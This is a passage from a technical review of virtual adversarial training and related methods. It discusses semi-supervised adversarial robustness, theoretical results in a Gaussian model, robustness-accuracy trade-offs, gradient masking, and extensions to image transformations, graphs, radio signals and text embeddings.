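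The two-coordinate logistic classifier shows how this could happen when a common factor $c$ scales its logits. At $c=1$, the worst perturbation lowers the prediction from 0.8 to 0.708. If the clean prediction is held constant, the derivative of the divergence with respect to $c$ is $-0.081$, so gradient descent makes the logits larger. If the clean prediction can also change, the derivative is $+0.029$, so gradient descent shrinks the logits towards zero and the prediction towards even odds. The labelled loss opposes this at the labelled inputs, but a flexible network can fit those inputs and still move its predictions towards even odds everywhere else.

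Carmon and colleagues saw no such collapse when they let the gradient pass through both predictions in their comparison without pseudo-labels. A smaller network trained this way had a clean accuracy of 81.5%, about the same as without unlabelled data, and freezing the target made no difference to the final result. They had labels for all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, while Uesato and colleagues used 4,000 in many of their experiments, which may explain why only Uesato and colleagues saw a collapse.

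Carmon and colleagues also tried adding the conditional entropy term, which should discourage uniform predictions, but raising its weight from 0 to 0.6 cut clean accuracy from 81.5% to 60.0%. The same term had improved VAT in ordinary semi-supervised training.

### Unlabelled data in a Gaussian model

Both groups support their methods with theorems about a simple model that Schmidt and colleagues introduced in 2018. The model has two equally common classes, $+1$ and $-1$. An input of class $y$ has $d$ coordinates and follows a spherical Gaussian distribution centred at $y\mu$, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate. The vector $\mu$ has length $\sqrt d$, so its coordinates have a typical size of 1. An attacker can change each coordinate by up to $\epsilon$. The classifier predicts the sign of $\theta\cdot x$, where $\theta$ is the average of the training inputs, each multiplied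 by its label.

Suppose there are a million coordinates, $\mu$ consists entirely of ones, $\sigma$ is 31.6 and $\epsilon$ is 0.2. One labelled example is enough to train a useful classifier. The centre of each class lies about one standard deviation of the score from the boundary, so the clean error is about 16%. But $\theta$ is mostly noise, and an attacker who changes every coordinate slightly can shift the score by about five standard deviations, which causes nearly every input to be misclassified. With 100 labelled examples, averaging reduces the noise, the centres lie 9.5 standard deviations from the boundary, and the same attack almost never succeeds.

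Suppose the weak classifier from the single example labels 200 new inputs. About 84% of these pseudo-labels are right and contribute $+\mu$ to the average, while the other 16% contribute $-\mu$. The average is therefore $0.68\mu$ plus noise. The mistakes shrink the component of $\theta$ along $\mu$ but don't change that component's direction, and the predicted class depends only on the direction of $\theta$. The centres are now about 9.2 standard deviations from the boundary, so 200 unlabelled inputs and one label do almost as well as 100 labels.

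The theorems make this general. Uesato and colleagues assume that $\sigma$ is at most $d^{1/4}/32$. They prove that one labelled example and a constant times $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$ unlabelled ones give, with high probability, a robust error of at most 1%. Carmon and colleagues set $\sigma=(n_0d)^{1/4}$, where $n_0$ labels are enough for a clean error of at most a third. If $\epsilon$ is below one half and $d$ is large enough compared with $n_0$, then a robust error of 0.1% takes either

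$$4\epsilon^2\sqrt{n_0d}\ \text{labelled examples,}\qquad\text{or}\qquad n_0\ \text{labelled and}\ 288\,\epsilon^2\sqrt{n_0d}\ \text{unlabelled ones.}$$

Schmidt and colleagues' result shows that the extra data are necessary. With fewer than about $\epsilon^2\sqrt{n_0d}/(8\ln d)$ labelled examples and no other data, no method does noticeably better than guessing under attack. By these constants, the approach using unlabelled data needs 72 times as many inputs, but the example suggests the true ratio can be much smaller.

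Irrelevant data quickly raise the number of unlabelled inputs needed. If only half of the inputs come from the two classes and the rest are pure noise, Carmon and colleagues' bound requires four times as many in total as it would if all of them came from the two classes.

The model favours self-training because it assumes that the classes are round and equal in size and that some linear classifier is both accurate and robust, so the learner only has to find the right direction. The proofs also analyse pseudo-labels rather than a divergence penalty, so they justify robust self-training more directly than they justify VAT.

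### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

Networks trained for robustness usually do worse on clean images. When Zhang and colleagues raised the weight of the TRADES penalty from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7% and robust accuracy rose. On MNIST, clean accuracy hardly changed. Researchers disagreed about whether such drops in clean accuracy are unavoidable.

Zhang and colleagues give an example in which clean accuracy and robustness conflict. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the class alternates in stripes of width $\epsilon$. A classifier that follows the stripes has no clean error, but its robust error is 100% because every input is within $\epsilon$ of the other class. A classifier that always predicts class 1 has a clean error of 50%, and its robust error is also 50% because its prediction never changes. The classifier with the lowest clean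 error is therefore not the one with the lowest robust error, and more data would not change this.

In this example the true class changes inside the ball. Yang and colleagues asked whether that happens in real image datasets, and measured the smallest L-infinity distance between two images of different classes:

| Dataset | Closest pair, test and training image | Closest pair, both in training set | Usual attack radius |
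|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

Once a handful of noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels are removed, any two images from different classes are more than twice the attack radius apart, so the balls of that radius around them never overlap.

If any two classes are at least $2r$ apart, there is a classifier with no clean error and no robust error for perturbations of size up to $r$. For each class $i$, let $f_i(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest point of that class, divided by $r$. The classifier predicts the class with the smallest value. At a point of class $y$, $f_y$ is 0 and every other value is at least 2. By the triangle inequality, moving the point by up to $r$ changes each value by at most 1. So $f_y$ is still at most 1 and the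 others are still at least 1, and the prediction can change only through a tie, which requires moving the point by the full $r$. Each $f_i$ is locally Lipschitz with constant $1/r$, which is the sort of smoothness that VAT and TRADES encourage.

The theorem needs the full class regions to be separated, but the measurements cover only finite samples. As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, the results do not imply perfect accuracy on the whole distribution. In thousands of dimensions, even images of the same class tend to lie far apart, so the gap between samples is weaker evidence of separation than it looks. The proof also builds its classifier from the class regions themselves, which a model would have to learn in training.

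If robustness and accuracy are compatible on these datasets, the accuracy losses must have another cause. Yang and colleagues blame the training methods, which they say either fail to make the network smooth or fail to generalise. On CIFAR-10, their measure of local steepness was 426 for ordinary training and 13 for TRADES, but the gap between training and test accuracy on clean images rose from 6.2 points to 14.5. They added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. This helped a good deal on SVHN, but on CIFAR-10 it raised the clean accuracy of TRADES by only 0.2 points, to 84.7%, still nine points below ordinary training. Their experiments therefore point to a plausible cause but don't show that removing it would restore the lost accuracy.

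Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, trace the loss of clean accuracy to limited data. On CIFAR-10, they found that adversarial training reduces clean accuracy less as the labelled set grows. They also show that adding correct training data can increase the error. Suppose the true output is the first of three input coordinates, and the only training input is (0, 0, 1), with output 0. The simplest linear fit gives all three coordinates zero weight. After the input (1, 1, 0) is added, with its correct output of 1, the simplest fit gives the first two coordinates weights of 0.5. The error in the first weight falls from 1 to 0.5, but the error in the second rises from 0 to 0.5. If the second coordinate has five times the variance of the first in new data, the average squared error increases by half. The problem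 disappears when there is enough data to determine every weight.

Raghunathan and colleagues prove that robust self-training removes the trade-off between robustness and accuracy in linear regression, provided that outputs contain no noise, perturbations never change the correct output, and unlabelled data are unlimited. The pseudo-labels keep the robust model close to the standard one in the directions in which inputs vary most. For neural networks, unlabelled data recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Adding self-training to adversarial training raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 87.3% to 91.8%, while ordinary self-training on the same images reached 96.4% with almost no robustness. The experiment does not show whether more unlabelled data would recover the rest.

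## How robust the trained models are when attacked

A classifier is not robust at an input if an attack finds a perturbation that makes it get that input wrong, but when an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. Accuracy under an attack is therefore an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, and with a weak attack that limit can be far too high. Most published robustness figures for VAT come from weak attacks or from modified versions of the method.

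### VAT's own test

Miyato and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-10, one with VAT and one without. For each picture, they made two virtual adversarial examples, one designed against each network, and gave both examples to both networks. The paper plots the results as curves but doesn't include a table of error rates.

Both networks made more errors as the perturbations grew. At a size of about 0.1, people could hardly tell the altered pictures from the originals, and at about 1 the pictures were only just recognisable. Around that size, the VAT-trained network made far fewer errors than the other, whichever network the examples came from. At still larger sizes, it changed its answer more often than the other network. Miyato and colleagues consider this more natural, since the original label no longer fits a destroyed picture.

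This test is weak evidence of robustness because its attack is the same one-step search that VAT uses in training. That search has faults, such as sometimes moving an input away from the decision boundary. Miyato and colleagues did not include a multi-step attack in this test. Such an attack recomputes the gradient as it moves, so it can find harmful points that the one-step search misses.

### Gradient masking

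Even an attack with many steps can miss harmful perturbations if the gradients it follows do not lead to them. Researchers call this gradient masking.

This can easily happen with the logistic classifier from the earlier example. Its prediction at the input is 0.8, and the decision boundary is 0.28 away. Multiplying the weights and intercept by 100 leaves the boundary in place but raises the logit from 1.39 to 139. The probability of the other class falls to about $10^{-60}$, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero, so the computed gradient of the loss is also zero. A gradient-based L2 attack of radius 0.3 that used to succeed now fails, although the classifier is as vulnerable as before. VAT's search fails too, because the divergence it measures is also zero. The entropy term rewards confident predictions, so this problem is worth checking for when testing a network trained with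 VAT and that term.

One remedy is to attack the gap between the class scores instead of the loss. In the example, the gradient of that gap is 100 times the original weight vector, so the attack works again. Uesato and colleagues used such a gap in their stronger attacks. They also ran SPSA, an attack that uses no gradients and instead estimates the slope by comparing the loss at random nearby points. It would have been a sign of masking if SPSA had lowered accuracy more than the gradient attack, PGD, but their strongest network kept 64.9% accuracy under SPSA and 61.1% under PGD. A better gradient attack lowered accuracy to 56.3%, and they found evidence of masking on some of the images where only this attack succeeded.

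### One search step against ten

Uesato and colleagues also made the best-known comparison between a VAT-like method and training with a stronger search. They used 4,000 labelled and 32,000 unlabelled images from CIFAR-10, and 1,000 labelled and 60,000 unlabelled images from SVHN. The attack took 20 gradient-sign steps within an L-infinity ball, with a radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on SVHN. The table gives percentage accuracy under this attack, with two approximate rows calculated from the gaps they report between methods.

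| Training | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 32.5 | 66.0 |
| VAT adaptation, one-step search | about 39 | about 81 |
| Online targets, ten-step search | about 45 | about 83 |
| UAT++ | 54.1 | 84.4 |
| True labels for all images | 55.5 | 86.2 |

The ten-step search beat the one-step search by 6.4 points on CIFAR-10 but by only 1.6 on SVHN. The smaller radius used on SVHN may explain the difference, because a network is closer to linear over a short distance, so a single step comes close to the worst perturbation. On SVHN, the one-step method gained most of the benefit of the unlabelled images.

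UAT++, which adds fixed pseudo-labels, came within two percentage points of the accuracy reached by training with every label. Uesato and colleagues say it achieves over 95% of the improvement from the extra labels, but their figures work out to 94% on CIFAR-10 and 91% on SVHN. The percentages they quote, 97.6% and 97.9%, roughly match the ratios of the accuracies, not of the improvements. UAT++ was less accurate with fewer CIFAR-10 labels, reaching 51.9% with 2,000 labels and 47.7% with 1,000.

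The "VAT" in this comparison is the L-infinity adaptation mentioned earlier, which replaces power iteration with one gradient-sign step. Uesato and colleagues say their own method differs from it mainly in the number of search steps, so this baseline presumably also used adversarial training on the labelled images, where ordinary VAT uses the plain loss. The result is good evidence that a stronger search makes this kind of penalty more effective against attacks, but it does not give the robust accuracy of a network trained with ordinary VAT.

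Short experiments with attacks bounded in the L2 norm, which VAT also uses, gave similar results. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.87, adding unlabelled images raised robust accuracy by at least 21 points, about as much as adding the same images with labels.

### When a stronger attack changes the comparison

The results so far all come from the 20-step attack. For their larger networks, Uesato and colleagues also used an attack called MultiTargeted, which runs a separate search towards each wrong class, with 200 steps and 20 random restarts per class, and keeps the most harmful result. These networks were trained on all the CIFAR-10 labels, and some also used unlabelled pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn.

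| Training | Unlabelled images | 20-step attack | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | none | 52.93 | 47.10 |
| TRADES | none | 57.11 | 52.58 |
| UAT++, same network as TRADES | 200,000 | 62.18 | 53.35 |
| UAT++, about three times as deep | 200,000 | 63.65 | 56.30 |

Under the stronger attack, TRADES lost 4.5 points and UAT++ with the same network lost 8.8, which cut UAT++'s lead from 5.1 points to 0.8. The 20-step attack had therefore greatly overstated how much the unlabelled images helped that network. UAT++ with a deeper network still led TRADES by 3.7 points.

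This casts some doubt on the earlier comparison with VAT, because Uesato and colleagues report only the 20-step attack for VAT. The 6.4-point gap on CIFAR-10 could well remain under a stronger attack, but the 1.6-point gap on SVHN is small enough that it could disappear.

More unlabelled images did not always help. With 500,000 of them, accuracy under the MultiTargeted attack fell to 48.99%, lower than that of TRADES trained without unlabelled images. Uesato and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of images that belong to none of the ten classes.

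### Training on wrong pseudo-labels

Uesato and colleagues found that pseudo-labels improved robustness even when 48% of them were wrong. They split 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images in half and trained classifiers on between 500 and 20,000 images from one half, which gave error rates from 48% down to 7%. Each classifier then labelled 16,000 images in the other half, and a new network trained on these and on 4,000 correctly labelled images.

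Robust accuracy changed little as the pseudo-label error rose from 7% to 23%. A second version of the experiment replaced correct labels with random wrong ones. With about half the labels wrong, the advantage over training without unlabelled data was 8.0 points for random errors and 6.3 points for a classifier's own mistakes. A classifier's mistakes may do more harm because they are consistent. If it usually labels one kind of cat as a dog, the new network can learn to do the same.

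Pseudo-labels are still useful, even though wrong ones do little harm. With many unlabelled CIFAR-10 images, fixed pseudo-labels gave clearly higher robust accuracy than the network's own changing predictions.

### Robust self-training against a VAT-like penalty

Carmon and colleagues found the same advantage on a larger scale in the comparison described in the previous section. Their 500,000 unlabelled images also came from 80 Million Tiny Images. Their attack used 40 steps and five random restarts within an L-infinity ball of radius 8/255.

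| Training | Unlabelled images | Accuracy under attack | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | none | 55.4 | 84.9 |
| VAT-like penalty | 500,000 | 56.5 | 83.2 |
| Robust self-training | 500,000 | 62.5 | 89.7 |
| Ordinary self-training | 500,000 | 0 | 96.4 |

With half a million extra images, the VAT-like penalty gained only 1.1 points over TRADES, but the TRADES network in the table was slightly larger. When Carmon and colleagues trained the smaller network with TRADES, it reached 54.1%. Compared with that result, the VAT-like penalty gained 2.4 points and robust self-training gained 8.4. Ordinary self-training had the best clean accuracy but no robustness, so accurate pseudo-labels are not enough to make a model robust without a penalty or loss aimed at attacks.

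The penalty also differed from the one in published VAT by using an L-infinity ball and a ten-step search, which should have made it a stronger defence.

The entropy term, which had reduced clean accuracy in these experiments, also reduced robust accuracy. On a smaller network, a weight of 0.6 lowered robust accuracy from 53.6% to 43.4%, and a weight of 3 lowered it to 15.4%. Bui, Le and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Local and Global Compactness*, added an entropy term and a VAT-style divergence to adversarial training with PGD, along with terms that pull images of the same class together in an inner layer of the network. They report higher clean and robust accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but they used true labels throughout, so the entropy term was less likely to reinforce wrong predictions.

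Robust self-training with the extra images also prevented a form of overfitting. Without the images, Carmon and colleagues saw robust accuracy fall late in training while clean accuracy kept rising. Strong image alterations were a poor substitute for the extra images, even though they had overtaken VAT in clean accuracy when labels were few. Without unlabelled data or early stopping, the network reached 47.5% accuracy under attack. Cutout raised this to 51.2%, and AutoAugment, a learned set of alterations, barely changed it (47.4%).

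On SVHN, Carmon and colleagues could measure how much missing labels reduced accuracy under attack. Training on the 73,000 core images alone gave 75.3% accuracy under attack at a radius of 4/255. Adding 531,000 images with pseudo-labels raised this to 86.0%, and adding the same images with their true labels raised it to 86.4%.

They also certified some networks using the majority vote over noisy copies described earlier. Certified accuracy does not depend on the choice of attack. On CIFAR-10, adding unlabelled images raised it from 58.6% to 63.8% for L-infinity changes of up to 2/255, a quarter of the radius in the table. A VAT-like version without pseudo-labels also improved on purely supervised training, but by much less.

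### Ordinary VAT under strong attacks

Zhang, Huang and Xu (2019), in *On Model Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, tested VAT and other methods under attack. They report that their own method was much more robust than VAT on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They argue that VAT reduces the change in output only at the worst point in the ball around each input, which can leave other nearby points open to attack. Their method therefore adds a penalty on the size of the loss gradient throughout the ball.

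Taken literally, this argument fails, because if the largest change in the ball is small, the change at every other point in it is small too. The argument makes more sense as a criticism of how training works. Each update lowers the divergence at the one point the search found, and a different point may then become the worst. An approximate search may also never find the true worst point. Penalising the gradient at more points could help with both problems.

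Their comparison is not an independent test of VAT, since they were proposing a competing method. It also predates AutoAttack, a suite of attacks that Croce and Hein published in 2020 and that needs no manual tuning. Researchers have since used AutoAttack widely because it makes results from different groups easier to compare. There seems to be no sound independent measurement of ordinary VAT under AutoAttack or a well-tuned PGD attack. The available evidence suggests that VAT makes models more robust than ordinary training does, but it does not establish how much more.

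### How one-step training can collapse

Research on adversarial training gives reason for caution, because networks trained with a single gradient-sign step can become almost perfectly robust to that step and have no robustness to stronger attacks. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) describe this failure, called catastrophic overfitting. Within a few epochs, accuracy under PGD drops to nearly zero while accuracy under the one-step attack rises, sometimes above clean accuracy.

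They argue that the network learns to resist perturbations of only one size. If training always moves an image by 8/255 along the signs of the gradient, the network can lower its loss near the end of that step without lowering it in between. Teymourian and colleagues tested a collapsed network with one-step attacks of different sizes. Its accuracy dropped sharply at about 2/255 but stayed high at about 6/255. A multi-step attack can stop in the vulnerable region that a single full-length step jumps over.

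VAT has part of the same weakness, because it also moves each input by the full radius in one step. The results for gradient-sign training show that a low penalty on one-step perturbations is not evidence that the model is stable throughout the ball. They do not necessarily mean that VAT collapses too, because its random starting direction adds some variety and it uses a different norm and loss.

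### Using curvature to choose the step length

VAT uses curvature to choose the direction of a perturbation of fixed length, while SORA uses curvature to choose the length and takes the direction from the signs of the loss gradient.

Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss at the input, $p$ its signs, and $H$ now the Hessian of the loss. A step of length $\alpha$ along $p$ changes the loss by approximately

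$$\alpha\|g\|_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2\,p^{\top}Hp,$$

where $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the gradient's absolute values. If the curvature $p^{\top}Hp$ is negative, the loss rises to a peak and then falls. The peak is at $\alpha^* = -\|g\|_1/(p^{\top}Hp)$. To estimate the curvature without computing $H$, SORA compares $g$ with the gradient $g'$ at a point a distance $\alpha_0$ further along. This gives

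$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha_0}{1 - p^{\top}g'/\|g\|_1}.$$

For example, if the slope halves over the distance $\alpha_0$, the formula puts the peak at $2\alpha_0$. If the slope has not decreased, SORA uses its maximum step of twice the radius.

Training already computes both gradients, one to find the perturbation and one to update the weights. SORA obtains the second by continuing the usual backward pass to the input. It then averages the estimate over time and applies the average to the next batch. This adds almost no computation. Each pixel gets a random step length between zero and $\alpha^*$, which also prevents the network from adapting to a single step length.

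Teymourian and colleagues tested SORA with AutoAttack at a radius of 8/255. PathMNIST contains images of tissue samples, and ImageNet-100 has 100 of the ImageNet classes. N-FGSM adds strong random noise before the gradient step, and AAER penalises the unusual adversarial examples that appear when a network starts to collapse.

| Training | PathMNIST, clean | PathMNIST, AutoAttack | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, AutoAttack |
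|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient-sign step | 36.54 | 0.42 | 15.98 | 0.00 |
| N-FGSM | 74.86 | 1.90 | 49.38 | 15.52 |
| AAER | 81.43 | 1.89 | 48.26 | 17.18 |
| SORA | 84.88 | 35.54 | 57.26 | 18.56 |

SORA's advantage over the rival methods is very large on PathMNIST and small on ImageNet-100. Teymourian and colleagues did not tune the rivals separately for each dataset in this comparison. They say that a further search found no settings for the rivals that worked well on PathMNIST without a significant loss elsewhere. On CIFAR-10, SORA used its maximum step for almost all of training, so the curvature estimate made little difference.

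In a separate set of PathMNIST runs, SORA had 45.56% accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack, about ten percentage points more than under AutoAttack. Without the adaptive step length, accuracy under PGD fell to 17.23%. SORA needs labels, so it does not replace VAT on unlabelled data, but VAT could adapt the length of its virtual adversarial perturbations in the same way.

### Robustness to random perturbations

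Besides worst-case accuracy, robustness can be measured by probabilistic robustness, the chance that a random perturbation of a given scale leaves a prediction correct. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) proposed a method, PAT, that aims to raise this chance. The table gives the paper's results for a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Random, scale 0.1 | Random, scale 0.2 |
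|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.75 | 0.00 | 49.82 | 16.36 |
| One gradient-sign step | 87.16 | 0.01 | 88.88 | 59.91 |
| PGD | 82.00 | 45.80 | 95.26 | 77.03 |
| TRADES | 79.62 | 48.78 | 94.33 | 77.33 |
| PAT | 82.44 | 32.53 | 95.53 | 80.62 |

The figures for random perturbations can exceed clean accuracy, so they evidently cover only images that the network classified correctly to begin with.

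The network trained with one gradient-sign step withstood 89% of random perturbations at the smaller scale but almost no PGD attacks, so resistance to noise is very poor evidence of resistance to an attacker. PAT did best against random perturbations, beating PGD training by 0.3 points at the smaller scale and 3.6 at the larger, but it lost 13 points under PGD. That is a large loss for anyone worried about deliberate attacks, though Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir call it a "nominal decrease".

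Their theory is simpler than it first appears. They prove a lower bound on probabilistic robustness in terms of a KL divergence between two distributions. Written out, the bound comes to

$$\text{chance of a correct prediction} \ge 1 - \frac{\text{average loss under random perturbation}}{\ln 2}.$$

The loss on a misclassified input is at least $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, so if the average loss over the perturbations is 0.069, at most a tenth of them can cause an error. Improving this bound therefore means training on random noise, much as practitioners did before adversarial examples were known.

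In practice PAT is closer to adversarial training. It searches for harmful perturbations with noisy gradient steps, then gives slightly less weight to the examples with the highest loss. With the weighting factor the paper suggests, an example with a loss of 5 gets 99.5% of the weight of an example with zero loss. Such a small adjustment seems unlikely to produce the gains the paper attributes to it, which reach 3.1 points in one comparison. Some of those gains may be chance variation between runs.

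The table compares methods using small networks trained without extra data, so it does not show the best robust accuracy now possible.

### Natural corruptions

Blur, fog, poor lighting and sensor noise also alter images, but nobody chooses them to fool a particular network. They can change an image much more than these attacks do. Brightening every pixel by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes the image by more than three times the usual CIFAR-10 attack radius of 8/255. A network whose predictions are stable within that radius could still fail on the brighter image.

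Adversarial training helped a great deal against random noise, which is the closest the experiments above come to testing blur or fog. Blur and fog change many pixels in a coordinated way, so the result for noise may not carry over. Anyone who expects blur or fog should test the network on them directly, whether it was trained with VAT or against attacks.

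## Other definitions of a small change to the input

VAT defines a small change as one that stays within a ball around the input in pixel space, which fits natural images poorly. The ball can exclude changes that a person would hardly notice, such as a slight rotation, and nearly everything inside it is the original picture with noise added. VAT may therefore smooth the model's predictions over inputs that never occur and miss many that do.

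L2 distance can be a poor guide to how much a picture's content has changed, as with inverted colours. Shifting a picture of one-pixel-wide stripes sideways by one pixel produces twice the L2 distance that blurring the stripes into plain grey does.

Yu, Wu and colleagues, in *Tangent-Normal Adversarial Regularization for Semi-supervised Learning*, examined the neighbours of 500 CIFAR-10 photographs. For most of them, the closest photograph of another class was nearer than the closest one of the same class, or about as near. They argue that a good classifier must therefore change its prediction within the neighbourhood of such a photograph. But the measurement does not show that the ball VAT uses around a photograph is large enough to contain any other photograph.

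### Directions along and across the data

Yu and colleagues assume that natural images lie near a data manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. Moving along the surface turns one plausible image into another, while moving off it mostly adds noise. They give each kind of movement its own VAT penalty, with its own weight.

To find the surface, they first train a generator $g$ that turns a short code $z$ into an image. Let $G$ be the matrix of derivatives of $g$ with respect to $z$. A small change $\eta$ to the code changes the image by $G\eta$, so the worst perturbation along the surface solves

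$$\max_{\eta}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta^{\top}G^{\top}HG\,\eta \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|G\eta\|_2\le\epsilon,$$

where $H$ is the same Hessian as in ordinary VAT. The constraint limits the change to the image, since equal changes to the code can alter the image by very different amounts. Each round of the search multiplies $\eta$ by $G^{\top}HG$, solves a system of linear equations to account for $G^{\top}G$, and rescales the result. Backpropagation supplies all the products, so the computer never has to store the matrices.

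The second perturbation should be perpendicular to the whole surface, but enforcing this takes a lot of computation. Yu and colleagues only discourage overlap with the first perturbation, so the second may still lie partly along the surface.

Suppose $H$ has an eigenvalue of 1 along the surface and 9 across it. VAT then perturbs the image only across the surface, so its penalty doesn't measure the slope along it. With a separate penalty for each direction, training flattens the model's output in both.

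The table gives percentage test errors without image augmentation. All four versions include the entropy term.

| Penalty | SVHN, 1,000 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| VAT | 4.28 | 13.15 |
| Along the surface only | 5.62 | 13.87 |
| Across the surface only | 4.05 | 15.91 |
| Both | 3.80 | 12.06 |

The combination beats VAT on both datasets, but on CIFAR-10 either part alone does worse than VAT. The VAT figures come from the 2017 paper, which used whitened CIFAR-10 images, whereas Yu and colleagues did not whiten theirs. The combined method also penalises two directions per image instead of one, which might help even without a generator. A test with two perpendicular perturbations chosen by ordinary power iteration would separate the effect of the second direction from that of the generator.

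The method's accuracy also depends on how well the generator captures the surface. On an artificial problem with two rings of points and six labeled points, VAT's error was 23.8%. The new method's error was 12.5% with a surface learned by a simple autoencoder and 9.9% with the true surface. Adding the entropy term to the version with the true surface reduced the error to zero.

A variational autoencoder, which compresses images and rebuilds them, led to better classifiers than a generator that produced sharper, more detailed images. Yu and colleagues suspect that variety matters more than detail, because it lets the search explore more directions along the surface.

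### Searching over image transformations

If the user already knows some changes that preserve an image's class, there is no need to learn a surface. Suzuki and Sato (2020), in *Adversarial Transformations for Semi-Supervised Learning*, replace VAT's added noise with a transformation $f_\phi$, such as a rotation, and search for its worst settings $\phi$:

$$\max_{\|\phi\|\le\epsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid x,\theta)\,\big\|\,p(\cdot\mid f_\phi(x),\theta)\big).$$

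The search requires a transformation $f_\phi$ that is differentiable in its parameters $\phi$ and leaves the image unchanged at one value of $\phi$. At that value, the divergence and its gradient are both zero, so VAT's second-order argument still applies and one round of power iteration gives an approximate solution. Ordinary VAT is the case $f_\phi(x)=x+\phi$ with an L2 limit on $\phi$.

An affine transformation, which can shift, rotate, stretch and shear an image, has six parameters. A thin plate spline bends the image smoothly by moving 16 control points, and a flow field moves every pixel separately. Suzuki and Sato combined each of these transformations with VAT's noise and searched over the transformation and the noise together. The table gives percentage test errors.

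| Change to the image | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | SVHN, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Noise only (VAT) | 13.68 | 5.32 |
| Noise and colour scaling | 14.33 | 5.19 |
| Noise and flow field | 14.27 | 4.93 |
| Noise and thin plate spline | 13.06 | 4.12 |
| Noise and affine transformation | 11.70 | 3.10 |
| Random noise and affine transformation, no search | 12.71 | 6.06 |

The affine transformation helped most, probably because it keeps straight lines straight and so preserves an object's basic structure, which a flow field can break up. Colour scaling may have hurt performance on CIFAR-10 because it acted on whitened images, where it produces unnatural colours.

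Searching for the worst change lowered the error by 1.0 point on CIFAR-10 and 3.0 points on SVHN compared with random changes of the same kind. The random version also replaced VAT's adversarial noise with random noise, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of searching over the affine settings.

Suzuki and Sato also let the radius grow from zero during training, to smooth predictions inside the ball as well as on its surface. With a final radius of 10 on CIFAR-10, this lowered VAT's error from 14.31% to 13.26%. A fixed radius of 6 gave 13.68%.

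With only 250 CIFAR-10 labels, their method had an error of 36.3%, against 50.2% for the best of the older methods they ran. But Berthelot and colleagues got 36.0% from VAT with the same number of labels, so the training setup may account for much of that gap. The newer method also lacks one of VAT's main advantages, because its user has to know which transformations preserve the class.

### Radio signals

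Radio receivers sometimes have to identify how a signal encodes its data. Time shifts and phase rotations are natural transformations for this task, because they occur when the receiver isn't synchronized with the transmitter. But a large enough rotation can turn one symbol into another, so random transformations have to be mild.

*Geometry-Aware Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot Automatic Modulation Recognition* combines mild physical transformations of the signal with VAT's adversarial perturbations. The network first learns, without labels, to match two altered copies of the same signal. The physical transformations produce one copy, and a virtual adversarial perturbation with an L2 radius of 0.3 produces the other.

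There are no class probabilities at this stage, so the search compares the network's internal representation of the signal with stored representations of other signals and uses a softmax to turn the similarities into probabilities. It picks the perturbation that changes these probabilities most. A second loss keeps the representation of the perturbed signal close to that of the original, which is held fixed.

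On a benchmark with 11 kinds of signal, the full method reached 43.84% accuracy with one labelled example per class at each of 20 noise levels, or 220 labels in all. With neither the adversarial copy nor the second loss, accuracy was 34.94%. With the copy but not the second loss, it was 38.38%. The copy therefore seems to account for about 3.4 points of the 8.9-point gain and the second loss for about 5.5, although the paper credits the whole gain to the copy.

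Two rounds of power iteration lowered accuracy to 41.71%, and five lowered it to 40.82%. The paper suggests that a more thorough search pushes signals across class boundaries. Chance may also explain some of the drop, because accuracy moved by two to three points when the weight of the second loss changed from 0.5 to 0.6 or from 0.6 to 0.7.

### Inputs linked in a graph

Even the ordinary ball is hard to define in a graph, because a prediction usually depends on several inputs at once. For example, a graph network that classifies scientific papers from the words they contain and the papers they cite usually averages each paper's features with those of its neighbours.

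If a paper has nine neighbours and the network takes an unweighted average of all ten papers' features, changing that paper's features by $\epsilon$ moves the average by only $\epsilon/10$, while changing all ten by $\epsilon$ in the same direction moves it by $\epsilon$. When VAT runs on every paper at once, the worst perturbation for one paper also alters its neighbours' predictions and may cancel the effect of their own perturbations. Links can change too, but each is either present or absent, so it cannot be changed by a small amount.

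*Batch Virtual Adversarial Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Deng, Dong and Zhu, 2019) proposes two ways to perturb the nodes of a graph while keeping its links fixed. One perturbs only a sample of nodes that are far apart, so that the effects of the perturbations do not overlap. The other optimises the perturbations of all nodes together. The paper reports higher accuracy on citation networks with few labels.

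### Words and embeddings

Words are discrete, so text can't be changed by an arbitrarily small amount. But language networks begin by converting each word into an embedding, a list of a few hundred numbers learned during training. In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) apply VAT to these embeddings. They join the embeddings of all the words in a text into one long vector and search a ball around it with one round of power iteration.

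Unlike pixel values, word embeddings are learned, so the network could multiply them all by a large factor until a perturbation of fixed size had almost no effect. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow prevent this by rescaling the embeddings so that each coordinate has mean zero and variance one, weighting each word by its frequency.

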